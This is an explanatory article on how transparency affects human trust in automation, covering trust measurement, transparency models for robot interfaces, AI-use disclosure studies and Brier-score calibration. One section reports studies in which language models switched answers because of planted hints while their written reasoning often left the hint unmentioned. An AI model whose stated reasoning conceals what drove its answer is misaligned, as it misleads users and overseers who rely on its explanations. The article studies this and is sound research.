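# How transparency affects human trust in autonomous systems, and why the link has been little tested

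## Trust, reliance and the performance of a machine

Trust in automation is a person's attitude towards a machine that does part of their work, such as an autopilot, an alarm or a program that recommends decisions. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with technical systems, have measured it for decades, largely because people trust machines too much or too little. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes both problems. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take it off course for 24 hours until it ran aground, while some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost the benefits. A popular remedy is transparency, which means giving people information about a system's aims, reasoning, expected results or uncertainty. This is meant to make them trust the system about as much as it deserves. Testing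 that idea requires distinguishing a person's attitude from what they do and from how well the machine performs.

A laboratory task shows the difference. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) asked 193 novices to choose which of two uncrewed vehicles on a screen to send on a mission. Each vehicle had figures for travel time, fuel use and how easily others might discover it. The mission gave each figure a weight, and hazards such as thunderstorms changed the figures. A decision aid, the Recommender, used this information to name one vehicle as Plan A and the other as Plan B. Each novice made 120 such decisions, with 60 seconds each time to choose between the plans. The Recommender occasionally left out a hazard or miscalculated its effect, and some of these errors were large enough to make Plan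 B the better choice.

Reliance is depending on the Recommender, as an operator does by clicking Plan A. Trust is the operator's opinion of whether the Recommender will help. Its trustworthiness is how good it actually is at picking vehicles, regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, count capability, robustness and reliability among the components of trustworthiness. An operator with four seconds left may click Plan A without trusting the Recommender much. Another may trust it highly and still reject this particular plan after spotting a thunderstorm that it missed.

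### What trust is and what it rests on

Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the situation leaves them uncertain and vulnerable. Twenty years later, this is still the most common definition in research on trust in AI, according to Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) in *To Trust or Distrust AI*. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) point out in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* that when nothing is uncertain or at stake, people have control and do not need trust. Experimenters therefore have to create stakes, usually with money. Gegoff and colleagues offered a performance bonus of up to 18 Australian dollars, so their participants had much less at stake than a ship's crew would.

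Lee and See describe trust as an attitude that guides reliance but does not determine it. Beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an aid but lack the time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect behaviour.

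The beliefs at the start of the chain concern the automation's performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably and well it has served the operator's goals. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it for that. For the Recommender, performance is its record of good and bad plans, process is how it weighs fuel against travel time and adjusts for storms, and purpose is choosing vehicles for missions of this type.

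Reliability is evidence about a system's performance, while transparency is mainly evidence about its process, although a display may also state what the system is for or how likely it is to be right. People also reason from one basis of trust to another. A run of good plans suggests that the method is sound, which in turn leads people to expect more good plans. Lee and See argued that trust is sturdier when it rests on several bases, so there is reason to expect transparency to help. But in their account, evidence about process supports trust only if the operator can understand the algorithm and it looks capable of doing the job, so transparency should lower trust when it reveals a poor method.

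Trust in a machine also depends on the person and the circumstances. *Trust in automation* (Hoff and Bashir, 2015), a review of 127 studies, divides the sources of trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, situational trust varies with the circumstances, and learned trust comes from experience of the system. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), a driving simulator study, illustrates the situational layer. Drivers trusted an automated car less in heavy rain, with part of their pay apparently at risk, than on a sunny drive. The car also drifted slightly towards the lane marking in the rainy condition, so some of the drop in trust may have been a response to its performance rather than to the circumstances.

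### Reliability, accuracy and success rate

The literature uses the terms reliability, accuracy and success rate almost interchangeably to describe how well a machine performs. Reliability is the share of occasions on which a system does what it is meant to do. Accuracy is the share of its outputs that are correct. Success rate is the share of tasks it completes successfully, and users often know this rate only from the outcomes they have seen.

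A system's reliability, the accuracy of its advice and its success rate can all differ. In a hypothetical run of 100 missions, an operator accepts every plan from an aid like the Recommender. On 65 missions, the aid gets its information right and recommends the better vehicle. On 15, it miscalculates a hazard but still recommends the better vehicle. On the other 20, it recommends the worse one. Gegoff and colleagues counted a trial as reliable only if both the information and the plan were right, so by their rule the aid is 65% reliable, although its advice is 80% accurate. If 76 of the 80 missions with the better vehicle succeed, and 12 of the 20 with the worse vehicle also succeed, the success rate is 88%. An operator who sees only whether missions succeed therefore has reason to rate the aid more highly than an engineer who checks its calculations.

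The gap can also run the other way. If a robot must make ten decisions in a row, each with an independent 95% chance of being correct, it will complete the task without an error about 60% of the time (0.95^10).

Many experiments treat reliability and accuracy as one quantity. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, set an aid's "reliability" by controlling how often its advice was correct. Lebiere and colleagues described a search task in which a human commander's arrows were "100% accurate" and an automated assistant's were "70% reliable". Both figures gave the share of trials on which the arrow pointed towards the target. Treating the two as the same causes no problem in such simple tasks, where one output is the whole job, but it does when a reader applies the result to a system that works in many steps.

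Engineers of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks through a series of actions, now use "reliability" to mean more than a high average success rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) splits reliability into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and the severity of failures, and argues that an average success rate conceals all four. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also treats average accuracy as an incomplete measure. To measure consistency, an evaluator can run each task many times, calculate the share of runs that succeed, p, and average (2p − 1)² over the tasks. An agent that always succeeds on 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other 20 scores 1, while an agent that succeeds on every task four times in five scores 0.36, although both have a success rate of 80%. A user can learn which tasks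 not to give the first agent, but can't learn from experience which of the second agent's runs are likely to fail.

### Right and wrong advice, accepted and rejected

When a person can only accept or reject a recommendation, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct acceptance (hit) | Disuse |
| **Advice is wrong** | Misuse | Correct rejection |

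Misuse, or over-reliance, is accepting wrong advice, and disuse, or under-reliance, is rejecting right advice. The hit rate is the share of right advice that the operator accepts, and the correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that the operator rejects. Suppose an aid is right 80 times in 100, and an operator accepts 72 of the 80 right recommendations and rejects 12 of the 20 wrong ones. The hit rate is 0.90 and the correct rejection rate is 0.60. The operator has accepted 80 recommendations in total, the same number as were right, but has misused the aid eight times and disused it eight times. Comparing these totals is therefore a weak test of whether trust is calibrated, meaning that it fits what the system can do.

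Studies adjust these definitions in ways that affect how their results should be interpreted. Gegoff and colleagues counted a hit only when the operator accepted a correct plan and also judged correctly whether the information behind it was accurate. A low hit rate in their data can therefore mean that operators rejected correct advice, or that they accepted it but misjudged the information behind it, and only the rejections are disuse in the ordinary sense.

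The four outcomes also leave out what the person would have done without the aid. Someone who had already chosen Plan A before the aid recommended it has "accepted" the advice without relying on it. For this reason, most of the recent experiments ask for an answer both before and after the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this procedure in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. It lets researchers count how often people switch from a wrong answer to follow correct advice, and how often they keep a right answer despite bad advice.

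### Measuring trust

Most researchers measure trust by asking people about it. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) introduced the best-known questionnaire, which was published in a journal in 2000. People rate their agreement with twelve statements, seven expressing trust and five expressing distrust. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* entry (2025) noted that the scale's developers had tested single words and never reported how they turned them into the sentences used in the finished scale. *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues) examined whether the questionnaire itself biases the answers, and Kohn and colleagues cite it as evidence that the questionnaire biases them towards trust.

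The scale's developers treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension, so many researchers reverse the five distrust items and average all twelve into a single score. Scharowski and colleagues tested this structure by showing 1,485 people interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and analysing their ratings. A one-dimensional model fitted the ratings badly, but a model that separated trust from distrust fitted acceptably. A design change that reduced distrust without increasing trust would therefore appear only as a small rise in the combined score.

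Newer scales break trust into parts. The Trust in Automated Systems Test (TOAST) has nine items on how well people understand the system and how well they think it performs. Körber's scale has 19 items in five groups, including understanding, reliability and the intentions of the developers. The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, written to measure trust in robots, lets people skip items that don't apply to the machine. If a trust score includes items such as "I understand the system", an explanation can raise the score by helping people understand the system, whether or not they trust it more. Similarly, a reliable machine can score higher because some items ask about reliability. A total score from such a scale is therefore poor evidence about the effect of transparency on trust unless the changes in individual items are also known.

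Many studies measure trust with a single question instead. Kohn and colleagues found that the most common measures were scales researchers had made themselves, often with only one item. A single question can't cover much, but researchers can ask it repeatedly. Ebinger and colleagues asked drivers eight times per drive how much they trusted the car at that moment, which would be impractical with a twelve-item form.

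Other researchers count how often people accept recommendations, take back control, hand over a task or double-check the machine's work. When the answer is a number, they can calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves their answer after hearing the advice, divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice. Someone who first says 40, hears 60 and settles on 46 has given the advice a weight of 0.3, which is about the usual average, according to Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. They warn that a person who ignores the advice seven times in ten and adopts it fully the other three would also average 0.3.

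Trust ratings and behaviour usually go together, but *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* reports that the strength of the link varies widely. The two diverged in an experiment by Holland and colleagues. Eighty people judged whether images held more blue or more orange, saw an aid's answer, and could then change their own. Over 300 trials, the aid went from 50% to 100% correct for half of the people and from 100% to 50% for the rest. Trust ratings, taken every ten trials, showed no detectable difference between the groups and no detectable change over time. Dependence, the share of disagreements in which people switched to the aid's answer, drifted up in one group and down in the other. The evidence is modest, because the two trends differed clearly from each other but neither was significant by itself. People may also have switched more often to a more accurate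 aid without thinking any better of it, because a perfect aid disagrees with them only when they are wrong, which is probably when they feel least sure.

Task difficulty can also make reliance and trust diverge. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes how a harder task makes people rely more on an aid because they doubt themselves, even as the aid's own mistakes lower their trust in it. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* notes that two people can make the same decision to rely on a machine when only one of them finds it trustworthy. A study that finds more acceptance after an explanation has therefore measured a change in reliance, but not necessarily in trust.

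### Reading the results

Researchers report the size of an experimental effect using a few standard measures. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The correlation r runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two variables follow a straight line, with 0.1 counting as weak, 0.3 as moderate and 0.5 as strong. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in scores that one factor explains, after excluding the variation explained by other factors. Its conventional thresholds are 0.01 for a small effect, 0.06 for medium and 0.14 for large.

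Gegoff and colleagues gave operators an aid that was 65% or 90% reliable, with medium or high transparency. Both factors had a main effect on the hit rate, meaning a difference averaged across the levels of the other factor. Higher transparency raised the hit rate from 0.88 to 0.94 (partial eta squared = 0.13), and higher reliability raised it from 0.88 to 0.93 (0.12). The factors also interacted (0.07), meaning that the effect of each depended on the level of the other, so neither average describes the effect at every level. With medium transparency, operators using the less reliable aid had a much lower hit rate than those using the more reliable one (d = 1.06). With high transparency, there was no clear difference between them.

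These figures also depend on how far apart the experimenters set their conditions. If the two aids had been 85% and 90% reliable, the measured effect of reliability would probably have been smaller, even if people responded to a machine's mistakes in the same way.

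## What counts as transparency in an experiment

The measured effect of transparency also depends on what experimenters put on the screen in each condition. Two experiments may both compare "low" with "high" transparency but give people quite different information, which makes their results hard to combine. *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) lists eight things that earlier researchers took transparency to be: a communication, a process, a method, a mechanism, a property, an emergent characteristic, an explanation and a quality of an interface.

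Two models are more concrete about what to show people, and many experiments draw on them. Both come from researchers working for the US military, who expected one person to supervise several robots at once.

### What a robot should convey to its user

Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, thought that earlier studies had defined transparency too narrowly. Some had defined it as an explanation of why a robot behaved unexpectedly, and others as information about a system's reliability. He proposed a wider list of what transparency could include, grouped into what he called models.

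Four of these models cover the robot and its surroundings. The intentional model describes the robot's purpose and its general rules of behaviour, including whether it may ever override a human order. The task model describes its current goal, its progress, what it can do in the present conditions and any errors it has made. The analytical model describes how it makes decisions. The environment model describes what it has detected about terrain, weather, threats and time limits.

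Lyons illustrates the list with a search and rescue robot that hovers over one spot for a long time. The operator will suspect a fault if they believe it is flying back to base, but will leave it alone if they can see that it is checking a victim for signs of life. An operator who knows that the robot combines satellite images with data from ground sensors can also take over if an enemy has compromised the sensors.

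Lyons also wanted robots to convey the information they have about the human. The teamwork model covers who is responsible for which task and how much the robot may do without asking. The human state model covers signs that the user is overloaded, distressed or tired. Car makers were already developing systems that detect drowsy drivers and warn them or take control.

People can get this information from training as well as from the screen. Lyons expected training to teach them much of what they need to know about a robot's purpose and methods, and he advised caution about studies in which novices use a robot briefly. A well-trained operator in a "low transparency" condition may already know what the "high transparency" screen would have shown.

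### Three levels on one screen

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) defines transparency as how well an interface helps an operator comprehend an agent's "intent, performance, future plans, and reasoning process". The definition is accompanied by a structure taken from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which people grasp what is going on around them by noticing things, working out what they mean and then predicting what will happen next. Chen and colleagues proposed a level of information to support each step. Level 1 is the agent's current state, aims and proposed actions. Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account. Level 3 is the outcome it predicts, with the chance of success and the uncertainty of the prediction.

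Suppose an aid like the Recommender has to choose one of two uncrewed aircraft, Heron or Kite, to survey a bridge. Kite is faster in clear weather, but there is a thunderstorm on its route. The screen might show the following at each level.

| Level | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| 1. Aims and actions | "Survey the bridge as soon as possible. Plan A: send Heron by the northern route. Plan B: send Kite by the southern route." A map shows both routes. |
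| 2. Reasoning | "Arrival time counts for 60% of the score on this mission, fuel use for 20% and risk of discovery for 20%. Kite is faster in clear weather, but a thunderstorm on its route will slow it down." |
| 3. Projected outcomes | "Heron should arrive in 12 minutes with 45% of its fuel left. Kite should arrive in 16 minutes with 60% left." |
| 3. Uncertainty | "The storm is moving. Kite could take anywhere from 10 to 22 minutes." |

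Each level can expose a different mistake. Level 1 may show the operator that the aid is planning for speed when the commander wanted secrecy. Level 2 may show that the aid has missed a second storm or given fuel too little weight. The predictions at level 3 may show that the recommended aircraft would arrive without enough fuel for its next job. Designers can present this information graphically instead of in words. Chen and colleagues suggest larger icons for vehicles that will arrive sooner, fainter icons for vehicles that suit the mission less well, and wide margins around a projected path to mark uncertainty.

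The levels do not have to build on each other. Chen and colleagues noted that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), which reviews three research programmes based on the model, describes the levels as independent. Most experimenters have nevertheless added the levels cumulatively, comparing level 1 with levels 1 and 2, and then with all three. In this design, the kind of information changes along with the amount. If people do worst with the fullest screen, the predictions may have misled them, or they may have had too much to read. A condition with levels 1 and 3 but without the reasoning in level 2 would help separate these explanations.

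The information added in each condition also varies. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, compared five sets of experiments and found that all of them added the agent's reasoning at the second step but differed at the third. Mercado and colleagues added uncertainty, with statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". Stowers and colleagues and Selkowitz and colleagues added predicted outcomes, then uncertainty at a fourth step. In one study, Wright and colleagues added when the agent had received its information. Bhaskara classed all of these as "high transparency", although telling an operator that a report is an hour old is very different from providing a forecast of fuel use.

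The lowest condition also always gives participants some information. In another experiment that Bhaskara describes, participants in the lowest condition saw routes coloured red, yellow or green according to how much time or energy each stretch would take. Under Chen and colleagues' definitions, those colours are already a projected outcome. An experiment is less likely to find an effect from adding predictions to such a screen than from adding them to a bare recommendation.

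### Four displays that are harder to classify

The aid could also show information that doesn't fit neatly into the three levels, such as its confidence in its advice: "Plan A is 95% likely to be the better choice". This counts as transparency because it states uncertainty, although it gives no reasons. It is easy to confuse with the chance that the mission will succeed, which Chen and colleagues place at level 3. If bad weather gives Heron a 40% chance of reaching the bridge and Kite a 10% chance, the aid can be almost certain that Heron is the better choice while expecting the mission to fail. An operator who reads "40%" as the aid's confidence in its advice may reject a good recommendation.

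The screen could also show raw input data, such as the latest weather report and each aircraft's speed in clear weather. Whether this is transparency depends on what it reveals about the aid. From an independent weather report, the operator learns only about the weather. If the screen marks the report as the one the aid used for its recommendation, the operator can also see what the aid took into account and whether it left out a storm.

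Chen and colleagues included maps, sensor feeds and weather reports in level 1 transparency, because operators can use them to check a plan. Two experiments with RoboLeader, an agent that recommended route changes for a convoy, instead treated information about the routes as separate from transparency. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports that people in the first experiment had information about their original route only, while people in the second had information about both the original and recommended routes. Each experiment independently varied the reasons the agent gave. The separation makes sense, because someone with full information about both routes can judge a recommendation without knowing how the agent arrived at it.

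An after-the-fact explanation might read, "Kite arrived late because the aid did not have the latest weather report." Lyons counts information that people receive after an interaction as transparency, and this sentence describes the aid's process. Because it comes after the decision it explains, it can affect only later ones. It also confirms that the aid made a mistake, which is information about performance. To isolate the effect of the explanation, an experimenter has to tell every participant about the failure but give only some of them the reason. Lyons cites an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) in which people regained trust in a target-finding tool faster after learning why it made errors.

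The hardest display to classify is a stated reliability figure, such as "This aid has recommended the better aircraft on 90% of past missions". Both models would count it as transparency. Chen and colleagues list reliability and likelihood of error at level 3, and a history of past performance at both level 2 and level 3. Lyons's task model includes the robot's capabilities and errors, and he cites earlier work that defined transparency as an understanding of a system's reliability. But the figure gives no reason for any recommendation. It reports only the aid's performance, which researchers want to compare with transparency.

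A hypothetical experiment shows the problem this causes. Four groups rate their trust in an aid before seeing any outcomes. Two groups have an aid that is 65% reliable, two have one that is 90% reliable, and one group in each pair sees the true figure on the screen. Without the figure, both groups rate their trust at 60 out of 100. With it, the ratings are 45 for the worse aid and 75 for the better one. Average trust across the two aids is 60 with or without the figure, so transparency has no main effect. Reliability has a main effect of 15 points (67.5 against 52.5), even though people could only have learned about it from the figure. The interaction between the two factors would show that reliability affected trust only when the figure was displayed, but a reader who looked only at the main effects would conclude that reliability matters and transparency doesn't.

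Information about a system's reliability can help people decide which recommendations to reject if it is specific enough. In one of Lyons's examples, a rescue robot warns that its sensors are worse at detecting signs of life in mountains, so the operator can send a human search party there instead. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Rovira and colleagues that used green, yellow and red to mark how reliable each piece of information behind a recommendation was. An overall figure, such as 90%, is the same for good and bad recommendations, so it is clearer to treat it as a separate variable, stated reliability, than as a form of transparency.

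### Disclosing AI use and publishing information about systems

Outside human factors research, transparency often means only telling people that someone used AI. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites the transparency obligations in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act as an example of disclosure. A notice that AI helped write an article does not explain how the system works, how it reached its output or how likely it is to be wrong.

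Such notices can reduce trust in the people who give them. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments, in all of which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less than people who did not. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), a University of Arizona account of the research. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less. Softer wording, such as a statement that a human had reviewed the output, did not prevent the loss. Keeping quiet is also risky, because trust fell even further when a third party revealed the use of AI.

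Schilke and Reimann attribute the result to legitimacy, meaning how proper a way of working seems. A related paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, traces the concern to a departure from the norm that humans do such work. In all these cases, the trust is in the professor, the firm or the designer. Students could lose faith in a professor for using a grading program without thinking any less of the program. The experiments are therefore not evidence that people trust an AI system less when they can see how it works.

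Even for disclosure, the results vary with what people judge. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites research in which readers thought writers less qualified if a label said they had used AI, but trust in the quality of the text did not change. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) compared news articles that had no notice, a one-line notice or a detailed notice, and concluded that not every disclosure lowers trust. About two thirds of participants preferred the detailed notice.

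In a third sense, transparency means that developers publish information about their systems, such as training data, code or test results. Researchers and regulators can study this material, but it is of little direct use to an operator with 60 seconds to choose an aircraft. Publication also does not guarantee that the reasons a system displays are true. The language models tested in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) included two from the OLMo project, which publishes its data, code and trained weights. When a planted hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning did not acknowledge the hint in 43% of cases for the smaller OLMo model and 19% for the larger one.

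### Shown, true and understood

In experiments with a simulated agent, the experimenters decide what the agent recommends and write the reason for it, so they can make the two match. It is harder to know whether a language model's stated reasons are true. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. This text looks like level 2 information, but the model may have produced its answer in some other way.

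Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines this more precisely, requiring that the information that determines the answer pass from the prompt into the written steps, and from the steps into the answer. If that information can bypass the steps, they may be plausible and even agree with the answer without having produced it.

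Young tested faithfulness by planting hints in 498 multiple-choice questions and giving them to 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a hint led a model to switch to the suggested answer. Another language model judged that the written reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in about 70% of these cases, ranging from 40% for the worst model to 90% for the best. A rough keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, which are the part meant for the user.

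These percentages depend heavily on the test. Young's figure for the model DeepSeek-R1 was 75%, but it was 39% in an earlier experiment with less explicit hints. Classifying the same texts by a second method raised Young's overall figure from 70% to 83%. The results show that written reasoning often leaves out something that changed the answer, but they don't give a stable rate for ordinary use.

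Researchers also disagree about what an omission means. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns against treating a model's written reasoning as an explanation, citing an experiment in which changing the order of the options cut models' accuracy by up to 36%, although their reasoning never mentioned the order. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) responds to this line of argument by saying that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the reasoning may be incomplete because its length was limited. An incomplete explanation is better than a false one, but it can still mislead. If an aid tends to rank whichever aircraft is listed first higher, and its explanation mentions only the storm, the operator cannot tell when the order of the list has decided the recommendation.

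Readable reasoning steps can also be a poor guide to which steps affected the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had language models finish a piece of reasoning 50 times from each successive step and counted how often they reached the original answer. They counted a step as important if it changed that share. In one geometry problem, a model checked its work twice in nearly the same words. The first check made no difference, while the second uncovered a sign error and raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Other language models tried to identify the important steps from the text, and did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best achievable score. Du and colleagues did not test human readers. A step that the model would almost always write also scores low on their measure, even if the answer depends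 on it.

A true explanation can still fail if the user doesn't understand it. Chen and colleagues treat transparency as a quality of the interface, whereas Bhaskara defines it as the operator's awareness of what the agent is doing and why. By Bhaskara's definition, an experimenter has to test what people understood before claiming to have varied transparency. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*. They gave 45 students one of three displays for a ground robot, based on the three levels, and asked them questions about the robot and its surroundings. The richer displays did not significantly improve the answers. In a later experiment with the same type of robot, people understood the robot's reasoning better when the screen showed it with predicted outcomes than without them.

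More detail can also make a display harder to interpret. In the first RoboLeader experiment, people chose routes better when the agent gave a reason for changing course, such as dense fog ahead. When the message also stated how old the report was, people did only about as well as those given no reason. An hour after a report of fog, the road may still be dangerous or the fog may have cleared, and people had to guess which.

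## What it means for trust to be calibrated

Trust is calibrated when it matches what a system can do, but trust can match a system's average performance without helping people decide whether to accept a particular output. For example, in a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is right on average but doesn't help people decide which days to take an umbrella.

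### Average trust and trust in each case

Overall calibration means a person's average trust matches the system's average performance. For example, someone who correctly expects 80% of a system's recommendations to be right is calibrated overall. Case-by-case discrimination means trusting the system more when it is right than when it is wrong, so this person would also have to be more doubtful about the 20% of recommendations that are wrong.

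Forecasting researchers made a similar distinction decades ago. In *External Correspondence*, Yates (1982) reviewed ways of scoring probability forecasts and used "calibration-in-the-large" for the match between the average forecast and how often the event happens. Yates treated the ability to tell occasions when the event will happen from those when it won't as the core of forecasting skill, and warned that research stressed calibration, perhaps neglecting more important qualities.

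Lee and See used three terms to describe how well trust matches capability. Calibration is the correspondence between the two. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability, and it is poor if a large drop in capability produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is how far trust depends on the particular part of the system (functional specificity) or the particular moment (temporal specificity). An operator with high functional specificity might trust the Recommender's fuel estimates but not its allowance for storms. One with high temporal specificity would trust the Recommender less during a storm.

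Overall calibration is Lee and See's calibration applied to a whole system over a long period. Case-by-case discrimination requires both resolution and specificity, because the chance of an error varies from case to case and trust has to vary with it. Resolution alone is not enough, because a person may trust a 90% reliable aid much more than a 65% reliable one without knowing which of either aid's recommendations are wrong. If an experimenter gives the two aids to different groups and average trust differs, that is evidence that trust responds to reliability, but not that anyone can spot an error.

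People who are generally ready to trust machines can still be good at judging when to trust one. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues (1993) with automation of constant reliability. People who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%.

Trust can also match performance by luck. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes trust as warranted when it is caused by the system's trustworthiness. Someone who habitually expects machines to be right 80% of the time will look calibrated when using a system with 80% accuracy, but their trust won't change if the system's accuracy falls to 60%. To rule this out, researchers have to vary the system's performance and check whether trust changes with it.

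### Scoring trust as a probability

Researchers can measure both kinds of fit by asking people how likely each output is to be correct. This captures only part of trust as an attitude, but it puts trust on the same scale as accuracy. A rating of 5 on a seven-point questionnaire can't be compared directly with an accuracy of 80%.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between these probabilities and what happened, counting a right output as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. A user who gives an output a probability of 0.80 scores 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score has three components:

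Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives a short derivation. It starts by grouping the cases to which the user gave the same probability. For each group, let p be that probability, q the share of outputs that were right, and w the group's share of all cases. The average score within the group is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

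The next step is to multiply each group's score by w and add up the results. If a is the system's accuracy over all cases, the sum of w × q(1 − q) equals a(1 − a) minus the sum of w(q − a)². The three components are therefore:

- calibration error = the sum of w(p − q)²
- resolution = the sum of w(q − a)²
- uncertainty = a(1 − a)

Calibration error measures how far the user's probabilities are from the results in each group. This is a stricter standard than overall calibration. A user who gives a random half of the cases a probability of 1.00 and the rest 0.60 has the right average for a system with 80% accuracy, but a calibration error of 0.04. Resolution measures how much the system's accuracy differs between the groups the user has sorted the cases into. Uncertainty depends only on the system's accuracy, so the user cannot affect it.

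Two of these names can cause confusion. Forecasters usually call calibration error "reliability", as Siegert does in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, but it is unrelated to the reliability of a machine, and a low value is good. Lee and See use "resolution" for how much trust changes, while Murphy uses it for how much accuracy differs between groups. A user who sorts the cases well but gives a lower probability to the group where the system is more accurate has good resolution in Murphy's sense and a large calibration error. An analyst therefore also has to check that trust is higher when the system is right.

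### Better judgement with the same average trust

Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 cases. With an opaque display, the user knows this average but cannot tell the cases apart, so gives each one a 0.80 probability of being right. With a transparent display, the user can sort them into 75 that look sound and 25 that look doubtful. The system is right in 70 of the sound cases and 10 of the doubtful ones, and the user gives each sound case a probability of 0.933 and each doubtful case 0.40.

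| | Opaque display | Transparent display |
|---|---|---|
| Mean trust | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.053 |
| Uncertainty | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.107 |

The resolution with the transparent display is 0.75 × (0.933 − 0.80)² + 0.25 × (0.40 − 0.80)², or 0.053. The Brier score falls by a third, although mean trust is the same. If the user redoes the 25 doubtful cases by hand and gets 70% of them right, the expected number of successes rises from 80 to 87.5 (70 + 17.5).

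Transparency that works perfectly can therefore leave average trust unchanged, so an average questionnaire score cannot show whether transparency calibrates trust. The average can even rise while calibration gets worse. If a display persuaded the user to give every case 0.90, average trust on a questionnaire would probably rise, but the Brier score would worsen to 0.17. If researchers know how well the system performs, the average can show whether trust is too high or too low overall. With this system, a fall from 0.95 to 0.80 would be an improvement, but it would not show whether the user could recognise the errors.

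The same problem affects measures that subtract performance from trust. *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for monitoring trust while people use an AI system, subtracts an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness from an estimate of the person's trust, and classes the person as well calibrated if the gap is within a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.10, the user of the opaque display is well calibrated over all 100 cases, because the average gap is zero. But the gap is 0.40 in the doubtful cases, which is over-trust, and −0.13 in the sound ones, which is under-trust. Lebiere and colleagues made a similar distinction in their computer model of an operator, which could estimate an aid's reliability either in general or for a specific situation.

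Counting how often people accept advice can also hide the difference. Suppose two users each accept 75 of 100 recommendations and redo the other 25 by hand, succeeding 70% of the time. One redoes the doubtful cases and averages 87.5 successes. The other picks 25 cases at random and averages 77.5, with 60 from the system and 17.5 by hand, which is fewer than the 80 from accepting every recommendation.

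Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a method around this difference in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define a person's reliance level as how often the person follows the AI when the two disagree. They compare the person's results with those of two ideal decision-makers. The first is free to choose the best reliance level. The second has to keep the person's level but picks the best cases in which to follow the AI. The gap between the two ideal results is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between the second ideal result and the person's own is the discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. In the example, all ten successes that the random user misses are discrimination loss.

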